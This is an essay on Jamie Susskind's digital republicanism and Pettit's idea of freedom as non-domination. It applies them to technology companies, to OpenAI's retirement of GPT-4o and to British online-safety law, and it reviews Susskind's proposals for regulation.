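# Jamie Susskind's digital republicanism and the principle of non-domination

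## What does it mean to be free from domination?

Jamie Susskind is an English barrister who argues in *The Digital Republic* (2022) that technology companies hold unaccountable power over people, and that this power makes people unfree even when the companies use it well. On the most familiar view of freedom, a person becomes less free only when someone interferes with them, so Susskind's second claim needs a different theory. He takes it from republicanism, a tradition of thought going back to ancient Rome that opposes unaccountable power in general, not just monarchy. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, ranks the book among the most thorough discussions of republican liberty and AI.

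The modern version of the theory is mainly the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit, with the historian Quentin Skinner. Both developed it in opposition to Isaiah Berlin.

### Berlin's two concepts

Berlin's (1958) inaugural lecture at Oxford, *Two Concepts of Liberty*, distinguished negative from positive liberty. Negative liberty is the area within which a person can act without interference from other people. Positive liberty concerns who or what controls the person's actions.

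People lack negative liberty only when other people stand in their way. Someone who cannot jump ten feet in the air or understand the more obscure pages of Hegel is still free in this sense, because no one is stopping them. Poverty takes away this liberty only if other people's arrangements keep the person poor. The wider the area in which others do not interfere, the freer the person. Philosophers now call this freedom as non-interference.

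Positive liberty starts from the wish to be one's own master. Berlin thought this wish was harmless enough at first but later became dangerous. Once thinkers divide a person into a higher, rational self and a lower self full of appetites, a ruler can coerce the actual person in the name of the higher self and call the result freedom. In a 1962 television interview, included on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's page *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he said he saw no possibility of reconciling positive and negative liberty.

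Berlin's negative idea of liberty concerns how much control people live under, not who holds it, so he accepted that a "liberal-minded despot" could leave his subjects a great deal of liberty. He even thought it arguable that minorities and people of genius felt less pressure in Frederick the Great's Prussia than in many democracies. Pettit and Skinner attack the idea that people can have such liberty under a despot.

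### The kind master

The standard republican example is a slave whose master may legally treat him as he pleases but is good-natured and leaves him alone. On the negative view, this slave has a good measure of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Republicanism* draws out two further implications of that view that are harder to accept. It implies that this slave is freer than the slaves of a brutal master down the road, and that a slave who learns to stay on his master's good side by studying his moods becomes freer as his skill improves. Both sides agree that the skilled slave becomes better off, but they dispute whether he becomes freer.

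A follower of Berlin could accept all of this, as Berlin accepted the despot, and add that slavery is wrong for many other reasons. But Berlin himself once used a similar argument, which Pettit recalls in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. Thomas Hobbes had held that only an obstacle to what a person wants to do makes that person unfree. Berlin, apparently without noticing that the view was Hobbes's, objected that it would let a prisoner become free by learning to like prison. He thought a free person needs all the doors open, including those the person has no wish to go through. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but can shut any of them at will, so whoever walks through does so with his permission. If a prisoner cannot become free by changing his wishes, it seems odd that a slave could do it by charming his master. The parallel is imperfect, since charming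 a master really does keep doors open and learning to like prison does not, but it gives anyone convinced by Berlin's point about the prisoner some reason to accept Pettit's about the slave.

Skinner argues the same case from history. In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, an essay in the London Review of Books, he goes back to the Digest of Roman law, which divides all people into the free and the slaves and defines a slave as someone under the dominion of another. English critics of Charles I adopted this language. They argued that if the king may override rights whenever he declares an emergency, his subjects hold those rights only by his grace and so are not free. Skinner also draws on the Roman historian Tacitus to explain how dependence shrinks people's options without any threat. People who know that they depend on a ruler's goodwill avoid anything that might offend him and endorse whatever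 he already plans to do.

For Skinner, awareness of dependence is what limits a person's liberty. Pettit (2026), however, holds in *Domination and Subordination* that a person can be under another's power without knowing it, and may learn only afterwards that they were less than free at the time. Skinner's version better explains why dependence hurts, but unlike Pettit's, it has trouble explaining why a slave who has no idea that he has a master is unfree.

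### Pettit's three conditions

Pettit (1996), in *Freedom as Antipower*, gave the definition of domination that later writers, Hamilton among them, still quote. One person dominates another to the extent that the first

1. has the capacity to interfere,
2. can do it with impunity and at will, and
3. can do it in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

In the essay, published in Portuguese as *Liberdade como antipoder* (2010), Pettit defines interference as a more or less intentional attempt to make someone's situation of choice worse by force, threat or manipulation. Accidents and rewards do not count, but a refusal sometimes does. For example, a pharmacist who for no good reason refuses to sell an urgently needed medicine interferes with the patient. The capacity to interfere must also be ready for use. Pettit contrasts this with the old joke about a person who, when asked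 whether he plays the piano, says he doesn't know because he has never tried. The kind master has the capacity Pettit means, since he could have the slave whipped this afternoon.

A master can whip a slave "with impunity" if he would face no penalty and owe nobody an explanation, and "at will" if he can do it on a whim, without waiting for the slave to commit an offence. Pettit thinks power this complete is rare today, but plenty of people hold some of it, such as an employer who can dismiss staff on a whim or a jailer who can make inmates' lives miserable and hardly bother to hide it.

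If a kind master accepts a code of honour and will answer to people who reproach him under it, his power over the slave is a little weaker, because he cannot interfere with complete impunity. If he merely has gentle inclinations, the slave is as much at his mercy as before.

Under the third condition, domination varies in reach as well as in strength. A husband may dominate his wife only at home, and an employer his workers only on the job. A slave has hardly any choices outside the master's reach. Pettit gives a milder modern case, in which an employer could fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government but lets the worker speak at election time. In Pettit's terms, the worker then has latitude but not liberty, because speaking out still depends on the employer's will.

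In Pettit's 1996 account, consent makes no difference to whether a relationship is one of domination. People can put themselves in another's power by signing a contract, which is why republicans refused to recognise slavery contracts. Pettit also holds that the dominating party must be an agent, whether a single person, a company or a majority acting together, so a system or network alone cannot dominate anyone.

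### Interference without domination

The kind master dominates without interfering. The two ideas of freedom also differ when someone interferes without dominating, which Pettit illustrates with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Tonight she pleads and Bob refuses. He deliberately obstructs her choice, but he does not dominate her, because he is carrying out her instructions and she can end the arrangement by giving notice.

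Bob's refusal is harmless because Andrea controls the arrangement. Hamilton explains an earlier version of the example roughly in terms of the benefit to her. But if Bob had taken the key on his own initiative, out of concern for her liver, she would still be in his power, even though she might well thank him.

The cupboard example is weaker evidence against Berlin than it looks, because Pettit himself says that Hobbes, Berlin and the republicans all agree that an obstacle under a person's own will does not reduce that person's freedom. Berlin and Pettit differ more clearly over law. Berlin, explaining the classical English view, wrote that law is always a "fetter", even where it saves people from heavier chains. On this view, a good law takes some freedom away in order to protect more of it. Pettit denies that law need take away any freedom in the republican sense. Police officers, judges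 and parliaments interfere with people constantly, but they do not dominate them so long as a constitution effectively stops them from interfering at will and with impunity. He admits that this is a big condition. A judge may have some discretion over a sentence without dominating the convicted person, if that person can appeal. If a parliament passes laws that discriminate against a minority, a judge with no discretion might apply them without dominating anyone, but the parliament still dominates the minority.

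The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines both halves of the argument in an example. A distant empire rules a colony, giving its inhabitants no political rights but mostly neglecting them. The colonists revolt and win, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. On the negative view of freedom, the colonists are now less free, which most people find hard to believe.

Berlin answered that the wish to govern oneself might be as deep as the wish to be left alone, and perhaps older, but was a wish for something else. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the word "freedom" should mean, but it still has practical consequences. If the problem is only interference, a kinder master solves it, whereas if the problem is domination, the master's character doesn't matter and the remedy is to reduce his power. Republicans give a similar answer to critics who say that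 non-domination just means being unlikely to suffer interference, since a reliably gentle master makes interference very unlikely but still dominates.

Non-interference still has value. A community could regulate its members' lives down to the smallest detail, always under known and properly controlled rules. Nobody there would be subject to a master, but few people would want to live there. Republicans disagree about how to account for this. Some give non-interference and non-domination roughly equal weight, while Pettit by 2012 ranked non-domination higher.

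### What makes power arbitrary

The meaning of domination depends on how the master's power differs from the judge's. Pettit uses the traditional word "arbitrary" for the master's kind of power, which corresponds to what Susskind usually calls unaccountable power. In 1996 Pettit explained the word through the Latin *arbitrium*, a person's own will or judgement. In the extreme case, power is arbitrary when only the holder's own *arbitrium* restrains it.

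Pettit's book *Republicanism* (1997) added a test for whether interference is arbitrary. As McBride (2015) quotes it in *Freedom as non-domination*, interference is not arbitrary to the extent that whoever interferes is "forced to track" the interests and opinions of the person affected. A benevolent dictator may well track his subjects' interests, but he fails the test because nothing forces him to do so.

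By the time of *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit had come to prefer "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary", because "arbitrary" suggests caprice and a government could persecute a minority by strict rules without being capricious. On this newer definition, power is dominating if the people subject to it don't control it. A state can coerce its citizens without dominating them if they share equally in controlling what it does.

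Commentators disagree about how much changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the new word as a clearer statement of the same view. McBride sees a real revision that makes individual freedom depend on collective self-government. Suppose a council of guardians can make a king serve his subjects' interests and respect their opinions, but the subjects have no say over who the guardians are. The king's interference looks non-arbitrary by the letter of the 1997 test, but by the 2012 test the subjects are still under a power they do not control. So McBride seems right, at least about power over a whole population. Frank Lovett, another leading republican theorist, did not follow Pettit. He holds that power stops being arbitrary once effective and commonly known rules constrain it, whoever makes the rules.

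Pettit has consistently held that "arbitrary" does not mean wrongful. He distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, meaning an unchecked one, from a power of arbitrary interference, where "arbitrary" is a judgement about the act itself. To tell who is free on Pettit's definition, republicans need only find out who can do what to whom, and what would stop them. Readers who confuse the two phrases wrongly conclude that republicans must first settle what is just.

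### Antipower

Giving the master's power to the slave would only create a new master. People need what Pettit calls antipower, which comes into being as institutions reduce domination without creating more of it elsewhere. Pettit thinks this is possible because he does not regard domination as a fixed quantity that people can only share out. If two people can each punish the other for interfering, neither can interfere with impunity, so neither dominates. Antipower also differs from good luck. A slave who avoids being whipped through charm would be whipped if his charm failed, whereas someone with antipower can count on non-interference without having to please anybody.

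Pettit proposes three ways to produce non-domination. The first is to protect the weak, mainly through criminal justice and the rule of law, including some laws that no majority can change at will. The second is to regulate the strong, using elections, limited terms, the separation of powers and rights of appeal for governments, and rules against unfair dismissal, monopoly and deception for employers and firms. The third is to empower the weak with resources such as schooling, transport, social security, health insurance and legal aid, so that falling ill or facing a lawsuit does not put them at the mercy of a doctor or a lawyer. The state need not do all of this, since trade unions, consumer groups, women's organisations and sometimes market competition can do much of it.

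Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to judge how much protection is enough. People should have enough security in their basic liberties, the choices that matter for a decent life in their society, to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The test does not require complete protection. Trivial penalties can be left alone, and sometimes the prospect of social disgrace restrains the rich well enough without a law. More protection is not always better. Pettit warned in 1996 that a police force powerful enough to end all private bullying could itself be a worse threat than the bullies.

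## Why does Susskind say technology companies make people unfree?

Susskind applies the republican case against the kind master to the people who own and design digital technology. He argues mainly through examples, but his argument can be summarized in four steps.

1. Whoever controls a technology sets rules that its users must follow, watches what they do and shapes what they perceive.
2. This amounts to power over important choices.
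3. Users have no effective way to contest that power.
4. People subject to power they cannot contest are unfree, even when its holders use it well.

Steps 1 and 3 are empirical claims about technology and law, so evidence could disprove either. Step 2 is only partly empirical, because research can show which choices a company affects, but people have to judge which of those choices are important. Step 4 is philosophical, and no study of technology companies could prove or disprove it.

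### Rules written into code

In a podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Jamie Susskind Explains How to Use Republican Ideals to Govern Technology*, Susskind uses three examples to explain how computer code controls people. The first is that a library fines borrowers who return a book late, while a film rented on Amazon Prime disappears from the device when the time runs out. He then imagines someone taking a self-driving car to hospital in an emergency. The car might not go even one mile an hour over the speed limit, cross private land or stop in a no-parking zone, whereas a human driver could do all of this and accept the penalty later. The third example happened shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, when Twitter users who tried to share a New York Post article about Joe Biden's son Hunter found that the tweet would not send.

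Susskind takes the idea that code works like law from scholars such as Lawrence Lessig. Lessig compared ordinary laws to a door marked "Do Not Enter", which anyone can open and face the consequences, and code to a locked door. Tien's *Architectural Regulation and Social Norms* explains Lessig's distinction as one of timing, since law usually acts on people after they have done something, while code constrains them as they try to do it.

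The car is a weaker example than the blocked link because speed limits and parking rules are public law, and the carmaker only enforces them more strictly than the police do. The passenger still suffers a real loss, since he can no longer break the law for a good reason and answer for it afterwards. Twitter, however, both made its rule and enforced it. This is closer to Susskind's main complaint about code, which is that companies write it in private and for profit, whereas elected officials make laws in public. Companies can also set different rules for different people. Susskind imagines cars that let drivers with clean records go faster.

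He described the other two parts of step 1 in an earlier interview, Carnegie Council's *Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind* (2018). People who know they are being watched tend to avoid anything others might find shameful, so a company that collects data can change how they behave without giving an order. Companies that filter news and search results also influence what people care about, much as the chair of a meeting can kill a proposal by keeping it off the agenda. Susskind is more cautious about surveillance than about code. He told Democracy Paradox that it was too early to say exactly how surveillance would change behaviour, and that younger people might respond by becoming less easily embarrassed.

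To support step 2, Susskind points to matters much more important than the return date of a film: algorithms help decide who gets a job, a mortgage or insurance, and political debate now takes place on social media platforms.

### Why a platform cannot be neutral

Susskind argues in Digital Trends' *The world needs a better way to regulate Big Tech's unchecked power* that a technology company is still making a choice when it leaves its users alone. This answers the possible objection that such a company has little power over them. A platform that is neutral about everything people post is neutral about rape threats, and if it has no rules, some users will drown others out or hound them off the site. Republican thinkers have long argued that when those in charge don't intervene, the strong can dominate the weak.

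His other example is Google's autofill, which used to suggest antisemitic endings to searches that began "Why do Jews". Google defended the suggestions by saying they reflected what people had searched for. Susskind replies that Google amplified the prejudice instead of helping to reduce it, and he cites the Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel's view that neutrality favours the oppressor.

The argument doesn't require a view as strong as Wiesel's. A hands-off policy might sometimes be the fairest option, but the company would still have chosen it and could still drop it. Nobody at Google seems to have intended the autofill suggestions, so they hardly count as interference in Pettit's sense. But republicans care mainly that Google could change the suggestions whenever it liked.

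### The consent trap

Before using a new app, people usually have to click "I agree". In many countries this click is supposed to be their main protection against companies that hold their data. Susskind calls it the consent trap, because he thinks it strengthens the companies it should restrain. Hardly anyone reads the terms, and those who do find vague phrases about sharing data with "third parties". Nobody can negotiate the terms either. In a passage quoted in Khoo's review of *The Digital Republic*, Susskind writes that nobody could give meaningful consent, not even "a highly trained lawyer with an insatiable lust for reading boring legal documents".

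Shorter and clearer terms would reduce people's ignorance but not their weak bargaining power, because they would still have to accept the terms or go without. Pettit's theory leads to a more radical objection, since on his 1996 account consent makes no difference to whether one party dominates another. Even a user who had read and understood every line would be in the company's power after agreeing, so a republican doesn't need to show that people fail to read the terms.

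In other unequal relationships, the law imposes duties that don't depend on an agreement. A doctor owes a patient a duty of care whatever their contract says, and parents have duties to their children without any contract. Susskind asks why people who run powerful technologies should owe less.

According to The Irish Times, Susskind sees the technology industry as a "mild west" rather than a lawless "wild west", with a tangle of weak rules that mostly suit the industry. He also criticises Section 230, the US law that gives social media platforms broad immunity both when they moderate users' posts and when they don't. Britain and the EU give no immunity this broad, so on this point at least, step 3 is truer of the United States than of Europe.

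### "The idea of Elon Musk"

Susskind told Democracy Paradox that people subject to power they can neither understand nor control live in "a state of unfreedom". When Elon Musk was trying to buy Twitter in 2022, many people asked whether he would run it well. In Bristol Ideas' *Jamie Susskind In conversation with Andrew Kelly*, Susskind said the problem was not Musk but "the idea of Elon Musk", meaning that the health of public debate would depend on one private individual's wisdom and goodwill. His book makes the same point about the head of Facebook, in a passage quoted in Cohen's *Bringing the Internet under control*, where republicans object "to the idea of someone with Mark Zuckerberg's power", not to Zuckerberg himself.

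He supports step 4 with historical parallels. He says republicans wanted to end kingship rather than have nicer kings, to have rights at work rather than nicer bosses, and to abolish the laws that gave men power over women rather than hope for nicer husbands. The parallels are most persuasive to readers who already think a wife under the old marriage laws was unfree even if her husband never used his legal powers. Someone who thinks the laws made her insecure or insulted her, but did not make her unfree, will say the same of Twitter's users.

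The parallels also support different remedies. Republicans abolished kings and slavery, but took away only some of the powers of employers and husbands. Susskind wants to limit technology companies' power as labour law limited that of employers, so he can accept that companies will still own platforms.

Step 4 applies even when a company uses its power well, as Facebook's Oversight Board shows. Facebook set up this partly independent body to review its decisions, and the board has overturned some of them. Susskind calls it a positive step in one way, but he objects that it exists only because Facebook's leaders chose to create it, and other companies have chosen not to. Facebook's leaders resemble Pettit's master who accepts a code of honour, because users still depend on the leaders' willingness to keep accepting the board.

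### Market individualism

Susskind calls the outlook he opposes market individualism. He told Bristol Ideas that it already governs technology, although people do not always state it openly. Market individualists believe that society works best when individuals pursue their own interests, and that the state should do little beyond creating good conditions for property and contracts. Consent forms fit this outlook because they make individuals solely responsible for protecting themselves.

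Market individualism is narrower than liberalism, and many liberals would reject it. Susskind lists digital liberals, who focus on personal rights and accountability, as a separate group.

Susskind is worried about privacy, liberty and democracy. Some market individualists complain instead that companies make fortunes from people's data without paying for it. Susskind thinks they misidentify the harm, since one person's data is worth little and people get services such as Google free in return. Paying people for their data would also not protect privacy, liberty or democracy.

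getAbstract's summary of the book contrasts republicanism with the idea of freedom as non-interference. Market individualists tolerate great power as long as its holder does not interfere in people's decisions, while republicans object to the power even if it is never used to interfere. Lessig noticed something similar in the early years of the internet, writing in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* that people were so used to thinking of liberty as freedom from government that they did not see that code was regulating them.

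But market individualism combines the belief that freedom means non-interference with the belief that the state should mostly leave technology alone, and people can hold one without the other. Someone who holds the first may still want strict regulation, perhaps because they think Twitter interfered with its users when it blocked the link. Berlin himself accepted that law could save people from worse restrictions. So Susskind could be right that market individualism has failed and still be wrong about freedom. To decide between him and Berlin, readers need cases like the Oversight Board, rather than the blocked link, in which someone has power but uses it well or not at all.

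### Five views of freedom

Susskind had already described digital republicanism in his first book, *Future Politics* (2018). Varghese (2026), in a review of *Future Politics*, lists it as one of five views of freedom:

- Digital libertarians think that freedom means freedom from technology.
- Digital liberals want engineers to design technology so that it gives individuals freedom.
- Digital confederalists want people to be able to choose whichever technology they think best.
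- Digital paternalists want technology to protect people from the harmful results of their own actions.
- Digital republicans want nobody to be subject to the arbitrary power of those who control technology.

Varghese reads the book as a reply to Berlin, arguing that algorithms can narrow people's choices even when no human is forcing them. Unlike the objection about the kind master, this one concerns interference that people do not notice. A follower of Berlin could accept it by defining interference more broadly, as Pettit does when he includes manipulation.

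Susskind's ideas shifted between *Future Politics* and *The Digital Republic*. By 2022 he was using "digital libertarian" for someone who wants the government to stay out, a view close to market individualism. He now relies mainly on law and seems to have lost faith in what individuals can do. E-International Relations' *Review* of *Future Politics* connects his republicanism with the hope that citizens will become more digitally capable. When Digital Trends later asked him what individuals could do about the problems in *The Digital Republic*, he answered "very few" things and called it nonsense to think that people could protect themselves by being more tech-savvy.

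### What AI adds

AI mostly strengthens step 3. In 2018 Susskind told the Carnegie Council that algorithms were already helping to decide who got jobs, mortgages and insurance, and that companies kept them secret, which left citizens at the mercy of decisions they could not examine. He later added that even if a company opens up a machine-learning system, its own engineers often cannot explain why it turned down a particular applicant. Susskind admits that human decision-makers can be opaque too, since a judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones. But a judge has to give reasons, and the losing side can challenge them on appeal.

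Susskind argued in 2018 that owners and operators control their algorithms even when they do not understand how the algorithms work. This seems right for lending. A bank that does not know why its system rejected someone can still overrule the system or buy another.

His best-known example is a patent, granted to Facebook on 4 August 2015, for judging borrowers by their friends. In the passage quoted by Fortune (2015), a lender averages the credit ratings of the applicant's connections on the social network and continues with the application if the average reaches a minimum score. Susskind told Democracy Paradox that this might make statistical sense but asked whether it was fair. Discrimination law does not help the applicant, because it protects characteristics such as race, gender and age, not a person's choice of friends.

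Susskind describes the patent as a system for judging creditworthiness, which makes lending sound more central to it than it was. The digital-rights group EDRi (2015) reported that the patent's main purpose was supposedly to stop spam and that lending was one other possible use. A patent also does not show that anyone used the method. And since the method only averages some scores, a lender could easily explain it to a rejected applicant. So although the patent is good evidence that the law has gaps, it is poor evidence that AI is opaque. In another of his examples, which has more to do with AI, machine-learning systems have apparently found that people with Hotmail addresses are twice as likely to crash their cars. An insurer could charge these people more without anyone knowing why Hotmail addresses and crashes are linked.

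### OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. OpenAI gave no warning, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025). The next day, after complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Plus subscribers could keep the model. The following week OpenAI made it a default option for all paying users, and VentureBeat reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before removing it again. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026).

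*The Digital Republic* came out three years before these events, and the application of Pettit's three-part definition of domination that follows is not Susskind's.

The capacity to interfere is the hardest condition to establish. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o, but withdrawing a product is not always interference. Pettit counts a pharmacist's groundless refusal to sell an urgently needed medicine as interference, but he would presumably not count a café's decision to drop a dish from its menu. OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason, since it wanted to replace several models with one. Most users were probably in a similar position to the café's customers, though those who had built their work around GPT-4o were somewhat closer to someone who needs the medicine.

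A later practice looks more like interference. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that in late September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. OpenAI explained in its *Model Release Notes* that the aim was to respond better to people in distress, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI was in the position of Bob when he takes Andrea's key without being asked, though he may be right about her health.

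OpenAI comes closer to meeting the second condition, the ability to interfere at will and with impunity. It showed that it could act at will by removing the model without warning. It did not have complete impunity, because complaints embarrassed it into backing down within a day, but users could do little except complain. In *OpenAI Reintroduces GPT-4o in ChatGPT After User Backlash Over GPT-5*, Roth quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI would watch usage while it thought about how long to keep older models. In practice, "plenty of notice" was 15 days. In May 2026 the company gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for another model, o3. The longer periods are better for users, but OpenAI still sets them.

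The third condition is how many choices the power affects, and here it affected only the choice of model within one product. By January 2026, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, although free users could no longer choose it at all. The choice clearly mattered to some people. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest. About 13% mentioned relying on the model, for instance at work, and about 27% mentioned an emotional attachment to it. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." In Wu's larger sample, which ran until March 2026, 29% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o appealed to users' rights or to the legitimacy of OpenAI's decision. Both studies collected posts with the protest's hashtag, so they show what the protesters objected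 to but not how many other users agreed.

On Pettit's definition, OpenAI probably dominated some of its users, but only mildly. Skinner, following Tacitus, expects people who depend on a ruler's goodwill to avoid offending him. Some protesters pleaded with OpenAI, but another user in Lai's sample compared the company to a "tyrant parent" and called its new model nauseating. By Pettit's test, people who feel able to write this in public can look the company in the eye.

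## What do the four principles require of companies and governments?

OpenAI now gives more notice before it retires some models, but republicans would want someone else to set the minimum. In *The Digital Republic*, Susskind proposes four principles for laws of this kind, which he discussed with Bristol Ideas:

- **Preservation:** the democratic state must survive.
- **Domination:** law should reduce the unaccountable power of digital technology. Despite its name, this is a principle against domination.
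- **Democracy:** powerful technologies should, as far as possible, reflect the moral and civic values of the people who live under their power.
- **Parsimony:** the state should not become too powerful itself.

Only the domination principle comes directly from the argument about the kind master. In a passage that Hamilton quotes, Susskind calls the survival of the democratic state "the most basic goal of digital republicanism". The other three principles depend on that state to make and enforce laws. Susskind includes the parsimony principle because republicans fear governments as well as companies. He told Bristol Ideas that the last thing he wanted was regulation that only moved unaccountable power from corporations to governments.

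The democracy principle settles questions that the domination principle leaves open. For example, Facebook has a patent for judging borrowers by their friends' credit ratings. The domination principle implies that a rejected applicant should be able to challenge the lender, but it does not establish whether friends' ratings are an acceptable reason for refusing a loan. Susskind leaves that to the community. According to Hamilton, he requires algorithms to be technically sound and to meet the community's moral standards, as determined by democratic processes.

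### Counterpower

Susskind's remedies are forms of counterpower, meaning legal or institutional ways for people to contest and check the power they are subject to. Suppose a woman suspects a company's recruitment software rejected her because of her race. She would usually have to prove this, which is very hard if she cannot see how the software works. Susskind told Democracy Paradox that once someone makes a credible allegation, the company should have to show that its system complies with the law. It could not defend itself by saying the system was too opaque for anyone to tell whether it complied.

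In Pettit's terms, this takes away some of the company's impunity. The company can still turn people down, but it has to answer for its decisions, and it has a reason to build systems it can explain.

The company might meet this burden without explaining the woman's rejection. Susskind describes a proposal to test recruitment systems over a long period, compare how applicants of different races fare, and award a kitemark, a British stamp of approval, to the systems that pass. He accepts that a kitemark would show only that discrimination in her case was very unlikely. A court should therefore treat it as evidence and not as a complete defence, or her right to contest the decision would mean little. Shifting the burden of proof also helps only when the law forbids what the company did, so it would not help the borrower with indebted friends.

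Lawsuits work badly when the harm is spread across a whole society. If social media platforms together weaken democracy, no single user can show a court a measurable loss. For harms like this, Susskind wants legally enforceable standards, with certificates for products that meet them and inspectors who can investigate, as there are for food and factories. The law could set the goal and leave the method to the company. For example, the law might require a platform to have "adequate systems" for removing misinformation about vaccines, and a regulator would decide whether they were adequate.

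This keeps the state out of the details of running a platform, but a vague word like "adequate" gives the regulator a lot of discretion. Susskind replies that the law is full of vague tests, which become more precise over time. Companies would also need a right of appeal to the courts, just as a convicted person needs one when a judge has discretion over sentences.

Susskind would also place personal duties on senior people in the industry. When technology companies ask to regulate themselves as doctors and lawyers do, he points out that he is a barrister and his regulator can fine him or strike him off. A duty to act with integrity covers even technologies that nobody had foreseen when it was written. But it leaves the company as powerful as before, so it can only supplement the other remedies.

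Sometimes the republican solution is to break power up. Susskind wants competition authorities to consider media diversity and concentrations of power as well as economic harm. He doesn't care whether people call this antitrust. Under his approach, an authority could block a merger that lowered prices but gave one owner too much control over public debate. But a government could abuse this power more easily than ordinary antitrust powers. It could block a merger because it disliked the buyer's politics and claim to be protecting media diversity.

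Susskind suggests that citizens' panels could help with decisions like these. A panel might have from five to 500 members and sit for a weekend or six months. Members would hear the facts and discuss them under rules that give everyone a say, as Irish citizens did on abortion. He prefers panels to referendums, which he thinks make people talk past each other and then merely count the votes.

Panels would give some ordinary people a share in the control that Pettit's later definition requires. But most citizens would never sit on one, so they would still depend on elected politicians to answer for the result. Susskind accepts this because he wants panels to supplement legislatures.

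### Why the Oversight Board fails the test

Facebook's Oversight Board also provides a way to contest decisions, but it exists only because the company, now Meta, chose to create it. Susskind told Bristol Ideas that when good behaviour is optional in a competitive market, companies almost always put other commercial interests first.

Susskind's interviewer mentioned Google's ethics advisory council, which lasted only a few days. Susskind said that quite a few such panels had collapsed after it turned out that they had little power and were full of the industry's allies. He did not blame Google, because it has duties to its shareholders and few outside rules to follow.

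Meta's Oversight Board could therefore pass the republican test with the same members and rulings if the law required Meta to keep the board, follow its rulings and not interfere with its members.

### AI regulation without a general brake

In 2023 Democracy Paradox asked Susskind whether regulating AI properly meant slowing some of its current uses. He said he did not want to do that, because he was excited about the enormous benefits AI would bring. He was more worried that legislatures would produce slow and harmful regulation if they lacked money and expertise and industry groups had too much influence over them. He wanted to improve the political system instead of holding back the technology.

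Susskind accepts some restrictions. In the earlier Bristol Ideas interview, he said that brakes might "just sometimes" be necessary before someone released an "earth-destroying technology". The testing and licensing he supports would also delay individual products.

Susskind's position is consistent with republicanism, which objects to unaccountable control of a technology, not to the technology itself. But the weakness of governments could also be a reason to slow AI down, to give them time to catch up. He would rather involve the state earlier, with officials whose job is to anticipate problems.

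Joshua Huminski, who reviewed the book for Diplomatic Courier in 2022, thought it ignored the politics of passing such reforms. He described a gridlocked Washington in which lobbyists press for light regulation. Democrats and Republicans both dislike the present situation, but the left complains about monopolies and misinformation while the right complains about Section 230 and the hidden suppression of posts. Huminski also opposed a brake, which he thought would kill any digital republican system of government. But if he is right about Washington, waiting for better regulation could leave American companies unaccountable for a long time.

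Susskind seems to have kept the same general view. In a podcast for his barristers' chambers, 11KBW, just after the EU passed its AI Act, Davidson and Susskind (2024) discussed the "pressing need" for leaders to understand and deal with AI's effects on society. Susskind was also the guest on HSF Kramer's *Public Law Podcast Episode 16*, about balancing regulation and innovation. The law firm's page for the episode includes an unattributed quotation that AI is not "ungovernable", but that the concepts used to govern executive power may no longer be adequate.

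### British law in late 2026

Before Britain passed its Online Safety Act, Susskind supported the plan to make platforms keep adequate and proportionate systems for meeting aims set by Parliament. The *Online Safety Act 2023* now requires this for illegal content, including in the design of algorithms. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company the greater of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block a site. Users' right to contest decisions is weaker than Susskind proposes. Under section 21 of the Act, they can complain if a platform removes a post or bans them over supposedly illegal content, but the complaint goes to the platform itself. Enforcement is also slow. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating X, formerly Twitter, after reports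 that people had used the AI chatbot Grok to make and share sexual images of real people, including children. By mid-October X had fixed some faults in its age checks that Ofcom had pointed out, but Ofcom had not yet decided whether X had broken the law. Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images, because the Act does not generally cover what a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet (Ofcom, 2026). British law comes close to Susskind's proposals on platforms' systems, but falls well short on appeals and AI.

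### Can a democratic majority dominate?

Hamilton objects that Susskind justifies his rules for algorithms on democratic rather than republican grounds. Hamilton argues that Pettit values democracy because it protects people from domination, whereas Susskind makes the survival of democracy the most basic goal. But the moral standards of a democratic community can leave some of its members dominated.

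Suppose most people in a country disapprove of homosexuality, and their parliament orders platforms to hide posts about gay relationships. A platform that obeys reflects the community's values, as the democracy principle requires, but its gay users are now at the mercy of the majority as well as the company.

The parsimony principle does not solve this problem, because it limits how much power the state has, and a majority can oppress a minority with one short law and a small regulator. Susskind could give a better reply by letting the domination principle limit the democracy principle, so that a community's standards count only when they don't put some members in the power of others. He could then accept both French and American rules on hate speech but reject the law against gay users. He would also need courts and basic rights that a majority could not easily override, which Pettit recommends.

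Hamilton's contrast between Susskind and Pettit is less sharp if one uses Pettit's later work, in which a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in controlling it. Non-domination then requires democracy. But citizens do not share control equally if a minority always loses the vote, so Hamilton is right that appealing to the community's moral standards is not enough.

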